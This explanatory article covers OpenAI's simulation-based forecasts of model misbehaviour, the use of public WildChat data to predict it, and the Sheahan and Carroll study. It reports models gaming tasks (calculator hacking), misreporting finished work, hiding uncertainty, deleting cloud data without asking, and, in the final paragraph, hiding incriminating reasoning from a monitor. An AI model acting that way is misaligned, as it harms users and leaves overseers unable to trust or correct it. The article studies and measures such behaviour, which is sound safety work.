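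The researchers had refined the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. The simulation was less convincing in later use, fooling a newer judge 42% of the time in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in tests of GPT-6 Astra.

In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The very low rates for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats therefore don't hold for a newer model doing agentic work.

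### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't run the same check because only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. The researchers therefore tried using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of them and compared the results with each model's real rates.

The average error was 2.44 with WildChat, against 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to settle a close comparison.

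In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models and examined where the method fails. It worked best for ordinary conversation. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools, such as misreporting finished work, than for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

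Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the people who wrote those conversations had never used the model. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

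Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations, and the two rankings were almost identical. Both may partly reflect general quality instead of dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

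### How OpenAI uses the forecasts

In its safety report for GPT-5.4, OpenAI said it used the forecasts mainly to check for worrying regressions. It said it would have investigated further and judged the model more cautiously if the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more. By June it reported that the simulations had revealed gaps in its other tests and influenced both its mitigations and its release decisions. It hasn't published a threshold above which a forecast would block a release, or an example of a forecast delaying one.

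Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the replay predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many behaviours at once. At that threshold, about two of every 20 unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed significantly.

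For that release, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with real traffic. This cancels out much of the error from the environment, provided that the error affects both models alike. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 to measure how far the simulation was from reality. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

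OpenAI did not carry out the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation too much since forecasting the model's behaviour to compare those forecasts fairly with real rates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future safety reports.

OpenAI's internal coding simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases similar in size to those predicted when its staff used the model. It released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway because such actions remained rare, and advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

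In September 2026, OpenAI cited a simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks as evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as severely misaligned and 73 of Sol's. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. But the monitor identifies misaligned actions by reading the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor did not detect.
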